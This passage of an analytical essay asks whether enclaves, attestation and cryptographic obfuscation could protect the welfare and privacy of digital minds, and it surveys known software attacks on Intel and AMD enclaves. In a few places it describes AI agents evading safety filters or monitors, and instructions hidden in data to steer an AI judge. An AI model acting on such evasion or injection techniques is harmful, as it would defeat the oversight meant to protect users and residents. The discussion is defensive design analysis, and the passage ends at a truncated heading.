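The alternative is to run the resident and the check together inside the enclave, and to forbid running minds anywhere else. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system along these lines. A published wrapper program starts in an enclave, and the hardware measures it. The wrapper then loads a developer's private AI agent and passes everything the agent receives or sends through a safety filter. The enclave can sign each response, so a user can verify that the filter ran without learning how the agent works. Running in the enclave made the system about 34% slower on average.

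To adapt this for residents, designers would replace the safety filter with a welfare check and let it read the mind's internal states as well as its messages. Encryption could then help enforce a ban on running residents on other machines. If the resident's state leaves the enclave only in encrypted form, and only enclaves running the approved software can get the key, the host has no readable copy to run elsewhere. But this protects only minds that were created inside the system. A host can still run a readable copy it already has or create a new mind on other software, since neither requires the key.

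A sealed system could also supervise the host. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that checks each action against a list of permitted ones, blocks any that are not on it, and records every decision in a form that several regulators can verify separately. Attestation added less than 1% to the running time, though the design does not cover attacks by someone with physical access. A similar monitor could check the host's requests to pause, copy, edit or restore a resident. Enforcing part of a welfare floor would then not require measuring feelings. A rule such as "no editing without consent" is far easier to program than "no misery", as long as the software can recognise consent.

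Edits matter because a host might retrain a miserable resident to seem content. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how to attest to what someone has done to a large model, including fine-tuning (further training), with less than 11% overhead for common operations. For data too big for the enclave's memory, the method hashes each record as the enclave reads it and combines the hashes so that their order doesn't matter. Similar attestations for a resident could reveal every alteration since the last check without revealing the resident's memories.

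| | Checking a saved copy | Running the mind inside the check |
|---|---|---|
| What the check reads | A moment the host has chosen | Whatever happens while the mind runs |
| Who else can read the resident | The host | Nobody, if the enclave holds |
| Easiest way to cheat | Submit a contented or edited copy | Run other minds on other machines |
| Cost | Occasional | Constant |
| Who suffers if the software has a flaw | Residents whose copies are in the enclave | Potentially every resident |

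I think the sealed version is a much better basis for a welfare floor, because a check that reads only what the host submits provides little assurance. However, it would reduce the number of residents the hardware could support. If confidential mode made every resident's computations take 38% longer, hardware that used to support a million residents would support only about 725,000 at the old speed. If they took 2% longer, it would support about 980,000.

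It would also make the software around the resident critical. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent might exploit a flaw in the wrapper to get past the filter, and suggest loading the agent only as text that cannot execute commands. A brain emulation might allow something similar, with the resident stored only as data and run entirely by the published software.

### When an audit repeats the suffering

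A common way to verify a computation is to repeat part of it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include partial re-execution among the methods states could use to check each other's AI projects. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, suggests that an auditor could pick workloads at random and rerun them in a second confidential virtual machine, which would keep the data private.

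Re-running most software wastes some electricity and harms nobody. But re-running an hour of a resident's life might produce another hour of experience, in which case an auditor investigating torture would be repeating it. Some philosophers would deny that an exact repeat adds any experience. Given how much is at stake if they are wrong, a cautious framework would require permission to re-run a mind.

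Ordinary testing raises the same problem. Giving a resident 500 test prompts, as Schnabl and colleagues did with Llama, could mean starting a copy, questioning it 500 times and deleting it. Their design starts each user session in a fresh enclave so that no earlier user's prompts remain, but wiping the memory of a copied resident might amount to ending a short life.

Auditors may need fewer repeats. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol in which a model's owner runs many evaluations to support a statistical claim and the auditor repeats only a few. If g is the margin of error, the owner's work grows as 1/g² and the auditor's as 1/g. For a margin of 1%, the owner would run roughly 10,000 evaluations and the auditor 100, ignoring constant factors. The protocol deals with models and generated test cases, and nobody has adapted it to the recorded lives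 of minds. An adapted version would reduce the repeated suffering but not eliminate it.

Sealing the whole mind largely avoids the problem, because the check reads the resident's states the first time they occur. A saved copy might also be safe if the check could read it as a file without running it. But if distress shows only in how a mind's activity unfolds over time, the check would have to run the copy at least briefly.

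### How twenty verdicts can find one resident

A single pass or fail reveals very little, but a keeper who can keep asking new questions can learn almost anything. Suppose that one of a community's million residents has written an anonymous pamphlet against the keeper. The residents have registration numbers, and the keeper may write any yes/no check it likes. It first asks whether the author's number is in the lower half of the register. If so, it asks about the lower half of that half, and continues in the same way:

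1,000,000 → 500,000 → 250,000 → … → 1

Ten yes-or-no answers leave fewer than 1,000 candidates. Twenty are enough to identify one resident, because they have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. The keeper then knows who wrote the pamphlet, even though the enclave has worked perfectly and no human has read anyone's mind.

Limiting the rate would not be enough, since twenty questions at one a day take less than three weeks. The keeper must also be unable to change the question. Even then, the community has to be able to read the checks before agreeing to them, because twenty questions written in advance, one for each binary digit of the author's number, would work as well as adaptive ones. A check that is fixed, published and rate-limited reveals much less. If it fails one time in 1,000, each verdict carries on average only about 0.011 bits of information, where one bit is the answer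 to an evenly balanced yes/no question. Collecting twenty bits would take around 1,750 verdicts, all about welfare.

Publishing only totals also helps, but not if the keeper can choose which residents they cover. If 412 residents fail in a full run and 411 fail in a run that leaves one out, the omitted resident failed. So every run should cover everyone, or a group the keeper did not pick.

Trask and colleagues describe a way to keep part of a program secret while the enclave guarantees that the hidden part uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out. A keeper might like to hide part of a welfare check this way. But a community would be right to refuse, because the verdict has to leave the enclave and hidden code could leak other information through it, for instance by failing any resident who holds a forbidden opinion.

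Publishing the check makes cheating easier, though. Bicakci wants scoring rules hidden from applicants so that they can't tailor their documents to the rules, and Jin and colleagues concede that a malicious developer can practise against a public filter until something gets through. A host could likewise try thousands of small edits to a suffering resident until one passed. If an AI model is the judge, the host could also hide instructions to it in the resident's memory, as Bicakci fears applicants will do in their documents. I would still publish the check, because a secret one gives its keeper too much power, and I would run it at random times.

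### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a check wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy minds. In a community of a million residents, all tested daily, this produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. If ten residents are suffering and the check catches nine of them, the keeper receives about 1,009 alarms, of which fewer than 1% are genuine.

Today's filters do far worse than 0.1%. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a model that detects unsafe content, on real conversations with chatbots. It missed 46% of the unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones. At that rate, a community of a million would have about 110,000 false alarms a day. Misery in an unfamiliar kind of mind is probably harder to detect than toxic text, since people can read the text and usually agree on whether it is toxic.

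False alarms also undo the privacy that the enclave was meant to provide. If errors occur at random, a healthy resident with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day has about a 31% chance of at least one in a year. If a human inspector examines the resident's mind after every alarm, nearly a third of healthy residents will be searched each year. The right response to a failed check depends on what powers the keeper should have, but the number of failures limits the options.

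Requiring two failures in a row would cut the 1,000 false alarms to about one a day if the errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a resident with an unusual but happy mind might fail every time. Waiting for a second test also prolongs any real abuse. A resident running 1,000 times faster than a human brain would live through almost three years between daily tests.

A keeper could instead watch only the total number of alarms, which would protect privacy very well. If 1,000 false alarms are expected each day and errors are independent, the daily count would typically vary by about 32 either way. A host who began abusing 500 residents would push the count far outside its normal range, but abuse of ten residents would be too small to distinguish from normal variation, and a minimum standard is supposed to protect them too.

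### Machines that never report

All of this applies only to residents the check can reach. Baker and colleagues distinguish verifying declared computing from ruling out undeclared computing, which may be on known machines or in data centres that nobody outside has found. Attestation is mainly useful for verifying declared computing.

A welfare check can miss activity even on a single known machine. Gloria Z points out that an attestation report covers one confidential virtual machine, and that the hypervisor could start a second one without the monitoring. The isolation that protects residents from the host also prevents either virtual machine from seeing into the other, so the monitored one would keep producing valid reports and the check would not detect the second.

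Gloria Z gives a rough calculation of how much this matters for AI treaties. It appeared in June 2026 as a fellowship project published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does not necessarily share its conclusions. A data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and its owner hides 1% of the total:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ hidden operations a second

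10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 100 days

A treaty proposed by MIRI sets its strict threshold at 10²⁴ operations. Someone who hid 1% of one data centre could cross that threshold in a little over three months.

The same hidden 1% is a bigger problem for a welfare floor than for a treaty on training. The treaty can tolerate some hidden computing because a small amount produces only a small model, but even that much could be enough for residents to suffer. If one resident needed one GPU, the hidden 1% could hold 100 residents, and the host could begin mistreating them immediately.

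Auditors could partly check a host's declarations in several ways. Gloria Z suggests asking a GPU at random moments for a calculation that it could finish in time only if the declared data were already in its memory. Counters on the chip could record how much work it has done, but researchers have shown that such counters can leak secrets from enclaves, so a community would have reason to object. Energy accounting could show that a building uses more power than its declared residents need. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, would cover only the computations that the host chose to prove.

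Baker and colleagues propose looking for hidden data centres through people as well as devices, using whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The staff they have in mind are humans, who can leave work and talk to a journalist. In a community of digital minds, the likeliest witnesses may be running on the host's own machines, with no way to contact anyone outside.

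## Could an enclave protect a mind from the people who own the machine?

A welfare check can reveal mistreatment to outsiders only after it has begun, and someone must then act on the findings. The same kind of hardware could instead give residents control over their own environment, making it much harder for a host to abuse them. *Secure homes for digital people* (Christiano, 2021) gives the fullest account of how this might work. Christiano wants to guarantee digital people the right to control their own environment and the right not to be copied or rewound without permission.

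Christiano uses cryptography where he can and trusted hardware where cryptography falls short. He expects the method to remain too expensive for most digital people and hopes that most of them will be safe for other reasons. An enclave could provide much of the same protection sooner and more cheaply, but the resident would have to trust whoever made the chip.

### A home that the host can run but not read

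Christiano imagines living in a comfortable virtual home and deciding everything about it. The resident chooses whether to hear messages from outsiders and what form those messages take. It can visit worlds on someone else's server, but can limit what happens there and retreat home quickly. It can also pause itself for as long as it likes, or permanently, and nobody else can tamper with its mind.

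To build this, a programmer would write the home as a simple program, join it to the resident's code, and obfuscate the two together. Obfuscation scrambles a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can see how it works. (Ordinary encryption also makes a program unreadable, but the program must be decrypted before it can run.) The host would receive only the scrambled version, and the resident would have to hope that no unprotected copies survived.

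Cryptographers who study program obfuscation mostly work on a form called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains in *Obfuscation* that with iO, someone who receives scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing can't tell which is which. This is weaker than the ideal, in which a scrambled program reveals nothing beyond its outputs, but researchers proved in 2001 that no general method can achieve that ideal.

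iO also applies to circuits, which take an input, produce an output and stop, whereas a mind keeps running and changing. Christiano therefore obfuscates a controller that contains a secret key and runs the mind one step at a time:

1. The host gives the controller the resident's encrypted state and a new input.
2. The controller checks that the state carries a signature from its own key, then decrypts it.
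3. The controller runs the mind and home forward one step: (new state, output) = C(old state, input), where C is the program for a single step.
4. The controller encrypts and signs the new state, then returns it to the host along with the output.

If the host changes one bit of the encrypted state, the signature no longer matches and the controller will not run it. According to Christiano, a malicious operator could still run several copies, restore old snapshots or kill the resident early, but could do nothing else. He leaves the proof as an "easy exercise", while jokingly acknowledging that such assurances in cryptography can turn out to be wrong.

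### What the scrambling would cost

Christiano estimated that full obfuscation would slow computation by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. He therefore suggests obfuscating very little and running most of the mind under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Kun (2026) explains in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* that this hides all information about the inputs, the outputs and anything in between from the computer. But since the outputs are encrypted, someone other than the host has to hold the key. In Christiano's design, the obfuscated controller holds it and decrypts only results that it has verified.

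Delegation might reduce the overhead further. Untrusted hardware would do most of the work and prove to the controller that it did so correctly. Such a proof doesn't keep the mind secret, but Christiano is willing to let the host find out that it is simulating a brain, as long as it can't read the brain's state. He thinks this might greatly reduce the overhead of secrecy.

| Method | Christiano's guess at the slowdown | Computer time for one day of life at human speed |
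|---|---|---|
| Obfuscating everything | About 10,000,000,000 | 27 million years |
| Homomorphic encryption with a small obfuscated controller | 100 to 1,000 | 100 days to 2.7 years |
| Delegation and other savings, if they go well | About 2 | 2 days |
| The same, if they go badly | 10 to 10,000 | 10 days to 27 years |

The last column assumes a computer that would run the unprotected mind at exactly human speed.

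Research since 2021 has confirmed that obfuscation is the part that takes the most computation. Buterin estimates that the most rigorous schemes need more than λ¹⁰ steps, where λ measures how hard the scheme is to break and is usually 100 or 120. At λ = 100, λ¹⁰ is 10²⁰, which is ten billion times Christiano's figure of ten billion. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) presents a newer scheme that speeds up one major step by a factor of at least 2¹¹⁸, but another step still takes far too long. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), Buterin calls the newer scheme's running time "planetary" instead of galactic, and warns that the scheme rests on less tested assumptions.

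*Machina iO*, a roadmap from the Ethereum research team PSE, set a 2026 goal of obfuscating programs that take at least 64 bits of input, the equivalent of eight letters of text. Homomorphic encryption is further along, but Kun's examples are small machine-learning models.

The idea of obfuscating only a small core has caught on, though. In *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, Suegami and Bottazzi (2025) propose a single obfuscated circuit that could serve any application, using homomorphic encryption and short proofs of correctness for the remaining work. Several parties could create the circuit together, and it would be secure if at least one of them was honest. Residents would then not have to rely on any single programmer being trustworthy, at least when the controller was made.

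Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) describes a very different approach, which fills a program with junk operations and repeatedly replaces small pieces of it with equivalent ones. He calls it a wild and risky bet. Its inventors hope that AI can compress three decades of attacks and repairs into a few years, so forecasts of how much computation obfuscation will require could soon be out of date.

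Hiding a program takes much less computing time with specialised hardware than with software alone. *HOP* (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, 2017) describes a processor with a built-in secret key that runs encrypted programs and hides their code, timing and memory access patterns. Programs ran 8 to 76 times slower on the prototype. An earlier software-only method took about 3.3 hours to obfuscate a program that only recognised one 80-bit number, and three minutes to run it. The 2001 impossibility result concerns software alone, so it does not rule out HOP.

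The enclaves on sale today hide less than HOP does, but they often slow programs by only a few per cent. An enclave running a published version of Christiano's home could therefore offer much of his first right long before obfuscation is practical. Its weakness is that the secrets are inside the host's building. HOP's design does not cover attacks that measure the chip's power use or cause faults in it, and it assumes that the manufacturer never reveals the key.

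### Why software cannot prevent a rewind

Even perfect obfuscation would leave the resident vulnerable to rewinding. Suppose a host saves a resident's encrypted state, asks for a password and is refused. The host can restore the saved state and ask differently, and the resident won't remember the first attempt. The host needs only one success, and even if just one approach in a million would work, a billion attempts would produce about 1,000. Christiano concludes that someone in this kind of home would be safe from the worst abuses but still open to extreme manipulation.

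Software alone can't stop the host from restoring an old saved state. A saved state is data that can be copied without changing the original, and the controller gets all its input from the host, so it can't tell last week's state from today's. The controller could record which state came last, but the host would store that record too and could restore an old version of it. Buterin similarly notes that an obfuscated program can't by itself prevent someone from spending the same coin twice, because the program can be copied. HOP doesn't help either, because by design it lets the owner run a hidden program many times on inputs of the owner's choice.

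### A counter that only goes up

Christiano's remedy is a small tamper-resistant device with a secret key and a counter, k. When the host submits an input x, the device signs the pair (x, k) and adds one to k. The controller accepts an input only if the device has signed it together with the number that should come next for the resident's current state.

Suppose that the counter stands at 7 and the host wants the resident's password:

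| Step | State the host loads | Input | Number the device signs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday's, which expects 7 | A greeting | 7 | The controller accepts it, and Tuesday's state expects 8 |
| 2 | Tuesday's, which expects 8 | A request for the password | 8 | The resident refuses, and Wednesday's state expects 9 |
| 3 | Tuesday's again, which expects 8 | A cleverer request | 9 | The controller rejects it |

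Only the original request has a signature numbered 8, so the host can resubmit that request and get the same refusal, but can't try a new one. The counter must be inside the tamper-resistant device because a host might be able to feed old contents of ordinary memory back to the processor.

This stops a host from learning anything by rewinding, but a sadistic host could still use the original signatures to replay one terrible hour exactly, a million times. Whether that adds to the suffering is disputed, as it is when an auditor re-runs a mind. Residents who control their home can shut out the host, which makes them less likely to have a terrible hour to replay.

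The resident also depends on the device. If the device breaks, or if the host signs an input and then loses the signature, the resident can never take another step. Backups don't help much, as one reader of Christiano's essay pointed out. A restored backup would have to receive every signed input since it was saved, and a hostile host probably wouldn't have kept them all.

A resident who wants a copy can authorise one by giving the copy the public key of a different device. Christiano adds that a trusted outsider could do the signing instead, but every new input would then have to be sent to that person and back.

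### A hundred devices with two secrets each

Christiano also describes a version with simpler hardware. Each device holds two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. A trusted manufacturer gives the device a serial number n and stores two signatures in it, one on (n, 0) and one on (n, 1). The resident's state lists 100 of these devices, and each step goes as follows:

1. The host submits an input and the serial numbers of 100 fresh devices for the next step.
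2. The controller hashes the input and the serial numbers into a string of 100 bits.
3. For each bit, the host asks the corresponding device on the current list for its 0 secret or its 1 secret.
4. The controller verifies all 100 signatures and runs the mind forward.

If the host rewinds and tries another input, the hash will differ in about 50 places, so the host would need the other secret from about 50 devices, which won't release it.

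As Christiano notes, the scheme fails if a host finds two inputs with the same hash. A 100-bit hash is probably too short to prevent this. A host who can choose both inputs would expect to find a matching pair after roughly 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, attempts, which ordinary computers can manage today. A 256-bit hash, which needs 256 devices, would raise this to about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Even at 100 devices per input, a resident who took in one input a second would use up 8.64 million devices a day, so news from outside would have to come in large batches.

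In principle, replacing the devices with a small quantum computer could remove the need to trust a manufacturer, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Before each step, the controller would make the quantum computer irreversibly change a secret and prove that it had done so. Christiano gives this idea at least 85% odds of working, but says the details need an expert. The scheme would fail against a host whose quantum computer could run the entire home, and it would not protect copies made before the resident set up the secret.

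### What a locked-out host can still do

Christiano lists several ways a host might get in despite the cryptography. Someone could break the encryption, send the home trillions of malicious inputs until one exposed a bug, or talk the resident into handing over its own code. He suggests that residents might choose not to have access to their own code, for the same reason a shop might not give its cashiers the combination to the safe.

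Readers raised other problems, including that an attacker could train an AI model on everything a resident says and then practise on the model instead of rewinding the resident. The counter does not protect against this, and AI models are already good at imitating people.

Another reader thought that retreating to one's home sounded like solitary confinement. Two residents could still meet through a call between their homes that felt like sharing a room, but the host could cut the connection. The reply was that a host who can get nothing out of a resident has no reason to run it. This is a good answer to the worry about a host who wants slave labour, but it is less comforting if the host deletes the resident instead. The reader suggested that a trusted agency might regularly check that every resident was still running and punish hosts who could not show it. A framework keeper would be well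 suited to making these checks, which would reveal very little about the residents.

A third suggestion was to load each mind onto its own chip and then blow a fuse, so that nobody could write to its memory from outside. But the host could still copy the mind to an ordinary computer unless the chip blocked reading as well.

Several of these problems disappear if residents own the machines they run on, which one reply called "plan A". In a self-governing community, each resident would need its own computer in a place the leaders couldn't enter. But most residents would probably live in shared buildings, if only because fast-thinking digital minds would want to be close to the people they talk to.

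### Asking a blockchain for the date

One reader proposed that digital minds check the date against a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers extend one block at a time. Adding a block to a proof-of-work blockchain such as Bitcoin takes a lot of computation. Each mind would post its name and a hash of its current state, then refuse to continue until many new blocks had followed. If it saw too many posts under its name, it would know that someone was running other copies of it.

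The host could show the resident an old version of the blockchain and add fake blocks to it, but making them would take substantial computation. If the resident demands 100 blocks, which normally take ten minutes each, and the host has 1% of the network's computing power, faking them would take about 69 days. The host could hide the delay by pausing the resident, so the method can't stop a patient host from deceiving a resident once. But every new branch of the resident's life would need a new set of fake blocks, and faking them for a billion branches would take about 190 million years.

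This fits Buterin's view that blockchains can make up for obfuscation's inability to prevent copying. However, the method limits only the number of different timelines, because exact copies would all post the same message and the resident would see only one. It also needs a blockchain that the host doesn't control. A remote settlement might have only a local one, run largely on the same leaders' computers, and updates from any other could take years to arrive.

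### The agent that held its own keys

Developers from Nous Research and the Teleport and Flashbots projects tried a modest version of this with an AI agent called TEE_HEE. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an agent meant to be the only party with access to its X (formerly Twitter) account and cryptocurrency wallet. The developers wanted to prove that no human was secretly writing its posts. TEE_HEE went live on 29 October 2024, according to *truth of AI Agent*, a post by Phala, whose framework it ran on.

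Securing the wallet was easy because the software could generate the private key inside an Intel TDX enclave and never release it. The X account took more work because the developers already knew the password. They gave the enclave the login details of an email account, and software inside checked that the email account had no recovery options and changed its password. The software then logged in to X, set a new password, switched the X account to that email address, and removed phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions. The enclave then produced an attestation report that included the X account's name. Anyone could compare the report with the published code and confirm that the agent had taken over the account.

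The agent's independence had limits. Its memory and main program ran in the enclave, but the developers trusted an outside service, OpenRouter, to faithfully run the language model that wrote its posts. The agent therefore controlled its possessions but not its own mind, which is nearly the reverse of what Christiano wants. The developers could also switch off the machine, and after seven days the enclave released the passwords to them. *Setting Your Pet Brick Free*, an anonymous post that promotes a rival agent and its cryptocurrency, reports that X also suspended the account for six days.

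The seven-day release was a sensible precaution for an experimental chatbot. In a resident's home, a similar timer would eventually give the host everything the enclave was supposed to withhold. But if there were no way to open the enclave, nobody could help the resident when something went wrong inside.

### When the enclave holds a prisoner

TEE_HEE's virtual machine had no administrator login, and the developers could not inspect or influence it except by stopping it. The same arrangement would be very useful to a torturer. A host could write its own prison software, start it in a confidential virtual machine and load residents into it. Police who seized the server would find only encrypted memory. If they cut the power, the processor would lose the key, and the evidence and the prisoners might be permanently lost.

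Obfuscation could make this worse. Christiano assumes that the home reflects the occupant's wishes. If the host designs it instead, the home might give the occupant no way to pause or shut out messages, and nobody could edit the scrambled program to add one. Rescuers who obtained the file could refuse to run it, but they couldn't free the occupant. Restoring the occupant to a state from before the abuse wouldn't help either, because the signed counter would make that state accept only the inputs it received the first time, which are the abuse.

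An outsider can't tell by looking at the machine whether an enclave is a private home or a sealed prison. The framework keeper could require every enclave to identify its software, and treat failure to do so as a violation. The community might then publish standard software for a home in which the resident always controls the pause button, and each machine could attest that it was running that software without revealing anything about the resident. But a host could edit a resident before moving it in so that it never wanted to press the button, and the attestation would look the same, so the standard software would probably need to include a welfare check.

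An obfuscated home would have no chip to attest to the code it runs. Whoever obfuscated it could attach a zero-knowledge proof that the code was the standard home, but this would require even more computation, and obfuscation already requires far too much.

Residents could also abuse other minds. Christiano's ideal home contains computers that the occupant can use for anything, and he thinks they could have terabytes of memory and perform trillions of operations a second without adding much to the cost of running the occupant. That might be enough to run simpler minds where neither the host nor the keeper could see them. A welfare floor would have to apply to those minds too, so no resident could have a home as private as the one Christiano describes.

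## How have enclaves been broken by software?

An enclave protects residents and informs the framework keeper only while it keeps the host out. For almost a decade, researchers have broken into enclaves using only software that the server's owner could run. Chip makers have fixed most of the flaws, but new ones keep appearing. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) lists eight notices about confidential virtual machines between February 2024 and August 2026, about one every four months.

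For a welfare floor, it matters a great deal whether an attack produces a leak or a forgery. A leak lets the host read residents' memories, or the key to their saved states, while the welfare check still works and gives accurate results. With a forgery, a community that is failing its residents can show the keeper a passing verdict, even if the host never learns what any resident is thinking.

Patching a flaw works better against forgeries than against leaks. Once a community has closed a flaw that allowed forged attestation reports, the next genuine check will show how its residents are living. But a host who copied a resident's mind last year can keep running the copy on an ordinary computer, whatever anyone later does to the enclave. A leak can also lead to a forgery if it exposes the key that signs attestation reports.

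### Leaks from a processor that works ahead

Fetching data from main memory is slow, so a processor predicts what a program will need next and starts working on it. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data inside the chip. Another program can sometimes work out the data from these traces. Memory encryption doesn't help, because the processor has to decrypt data before using it.

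Foreshadow, published in 2018, used this weakness against Intel's SGX. Gloria Z describes such attacks as tricking the processor into making protected memory readable by other software on the same machine. Foreshadow also extracted the keys that Intel's own enclaves used for attestation. Anyone with those keys could have signed reports for enclaves that did not exist. Intel replaced the exposed keys and changed its microcode, the updatable layer of instructions inside a processor, to clear the cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave.

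Downfall, an attack published in 2023, exploited an instruction that speeds up the collection of scattered data from memory. It could leak values that other programs, including SGX enclaves, had recently used. Intel's fix stopped the processor from working ahead with the data the instruction collected, which slowed some programs down. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, slowdowns like this pressure organisations to disable protections.

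Skyfall, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google made public in November 2026, is a similar leak in AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD's processors predict where an item is in the cache from a short hash of its address. Different addresses can have the same hash, so the prediction can point to somebody else's data. AMD had disclosed a family of such leaks in July 2025 and issued fixes. *SKYFALL* explains that the processor also hashes physical and internal addresses this way, and that the fixes had gaps.

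One gap appears when a host deliberately makes a sealed virtual machine fail to start. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the processor has already put part of the machine's saved state in the cache when the start fails, and it skips the usual clean-up. The researchers recovered the contents of the machine's registers, which hold the data the processor is working on, including a disk-encryption key. They had altered their test machine to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker would have to stop the machine at the right moment, but a technique for that already exists.

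A leak of the disk key would probably harm residents most, because the key could unlock every saved state on the disk. Leaked register contents would reveal only a few numbers from one instant of a resident's life.

### Leaks that need no decrypted data

A host can also learn a lot from how a program uses memory. TDXRay, an attack from 2026, reconstructed word for word what people had typed to an AI model inside an Intel TDX machine. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser looks up each piece of it in a table. The host could see which parts of the table the tokeniser accessed, and worked out the text from that. Unmitigated Risk points out that the attack broke no cryptography. If residents resemble today's language models, a host might be able to read their messages in the same way.

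Encrypted memory can also leak information. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that SEV-SNP always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Suppose a welfare check stores a resident's status at a fixed address, as either "content" or "distressed", with nothing else in the same encrypted block. The host sees only two ciphertexts it can't read. But if it mistreats the resident and the ciphertext changes, it can guess which status each one represents, then track the resident's status without breaking the encryption. In 2024, an attack called HyperTheft extracted a model's weights through this kind of leak. AMD's newer processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor.

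Manufacturers will never fix some leaks. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* responds to researchers who showed how a malicious hypervisor might spy on a sealed machine through features that divide up cache and memory bandwidth. AMD considers this outside SEV-SNP's threat model and leaves the defence to software developers, who have to write programs whose memory use doesn't depend on secret data. Cryptographers routinely do this for short pieces of code, but doing it for an entire mind could be extremely slow, because what a mind looks up next usually depends on what it is thinking.

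### Errors that a host can cause

An attacker can also cause a protected program to make errors. Plundervolt (2019) used a software control that Intel provided for tuning performance by adjusting the processor's voltage. At the wrong voltage, the processor made arithmetic mistakes inside SGX enclaves, and the faulty results revealed secret keys. SGX protected the enclave's memory but left the voltage under the machine owner's control. Intel released an update that let machines lock the voltage setting.

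CacheWarp, a 2023 attack, made AMD processors discard data that a sealed virtual machine had just written, so the machine kept using older values. It exploited a faulty implementation of an instruction that empties the cache. Unmitigated Risk calls it the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity, its protection against tampering. In one demonstration, it recovered a complete private key in six seconds. AMD fixed the flaw in microcode for its SEV-SNP processors.

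A lost write could produce a false verdict even if nobody tampers with attestation. For example, a check might start with the verdict "pass" and change it to "fail" if a resident's distress score goes above 20. If the host can make the processor lose that change, the check will sign a pass. The keeper will see the right measurement and a genuine signature, because the right program did run. A careful programmer would start with "fail" and write "pass" only at the end, but the host could then try to corrupt the distress score instead.

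The StackWarp attack, published in January 2026, exploits a feature that helps AMD processors track a program's stack, the memory where it stores temporary values and its place in unfinished tasks. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found an undocumented setting that controls this feature and that the host shares with the sealed machine. By changing the setting, the host could move the machine's stack pointer and send its program down the wrong path. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack could recover a private key from one faulty signature and get past password prompts. AMD released microcode fixes in July and October 2025, but scheduled some patches for embedded processors for April 2026.

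Even routine communication between a sealed machine and its host is risky. A hypervisor normally sends interrupts, signals that make a virtual machine pause its current task to handle something else. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* describes Heckler and WeSee, two attacks in which the hypervisor sends malicious interrupts. Heckler could change a sealed machine's data and the order in which it ran its instructions. Part of the fix was to make the operating system inside the sealed machine stop trusting certain interrupts.

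### A weak hash under everything else

AMD processors accept new microcode only if it carries a valid signature from AMD. AMD signs a hash of the update, so the signature protects the update only if the hash function is secure. Google found that the check used an insecure hash function, which allowed someone with full control of a machine's software to load microcode that AMD had never approved. Since microcode determines what the processor's instructions do, an attacker who controls it could read a sealed machine and falsify its behaviour.

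Google announced the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, in February 2025 and said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The fix raised version numbers that appear in attestation reports. Google Cloud's customers could check for at least version 4 of the security processor's bootloader, version 24 of its SEV-SNP firmware and version 219 of the microcode. A careful customer would reject a report listing microcode version 218, even if the report had a valid signature and the right software measurement.

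### The table that could not protect itself

SEV-SNP records the owner of each page of memory in the Reverse Map Table (RMP). The RMP is itself stored in main memory, so it needs protection from the hypervisor, but it can't protect itself until AMD's security processor, a small separate core on the same chip, has filled it in.

*RMPocalypse* (2025), by Benedict Schlüter and Shweta Shinde of ETH Zurich, showed that the processor's main cores could interfere while the security processor was filling in the table. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a single write to the table could undermine the protection. The attack affected every AMD processor that supported SEV-SNP and allowed leaks and forged attestation. AMD released fixes in October 2025.

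SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives the flaw a severity score of 6.0 out of 10. Such scores are generally lower when an attacker must already have a high level of control over the machine. In a self-governing community, the host has that control from the start, so a keeper should not postpone a fix because the published score is moderate.

Four more attacks from ETH Zurich followed in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* covers Fabricked, which became public in April. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) describe BreakFAST in *BREAKFAST*. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) and *Mior* (2026) each describe the attack in their title. The researchers publish most of these attacks under the name XCA.

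| Attack | What the host interferes with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | The ownership table while it is being filled in | The host controls part of the table from the start |
| Fabricked | Routing on the chip's internal network | The security processor's writes never reach the table |
| BreakFAST | The addresses of internal devices, such as the power controller | The security processor writes values that the host chose |
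| Staleus | The match between the security processor's view of memory and the main cores' view | The host forges records about a sealed machine that has passed attestation |
| Mior | Routing, with a device that answers in place of memory | Start-up appears normal but part of the table is missing |

In all five attacks, the security processor's own cryptography worked. The attacks succeeded because the processor relies on surroundings that the host helps to set up, including the network that connects it to memory.

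### A thousand attempts, a thousand successes

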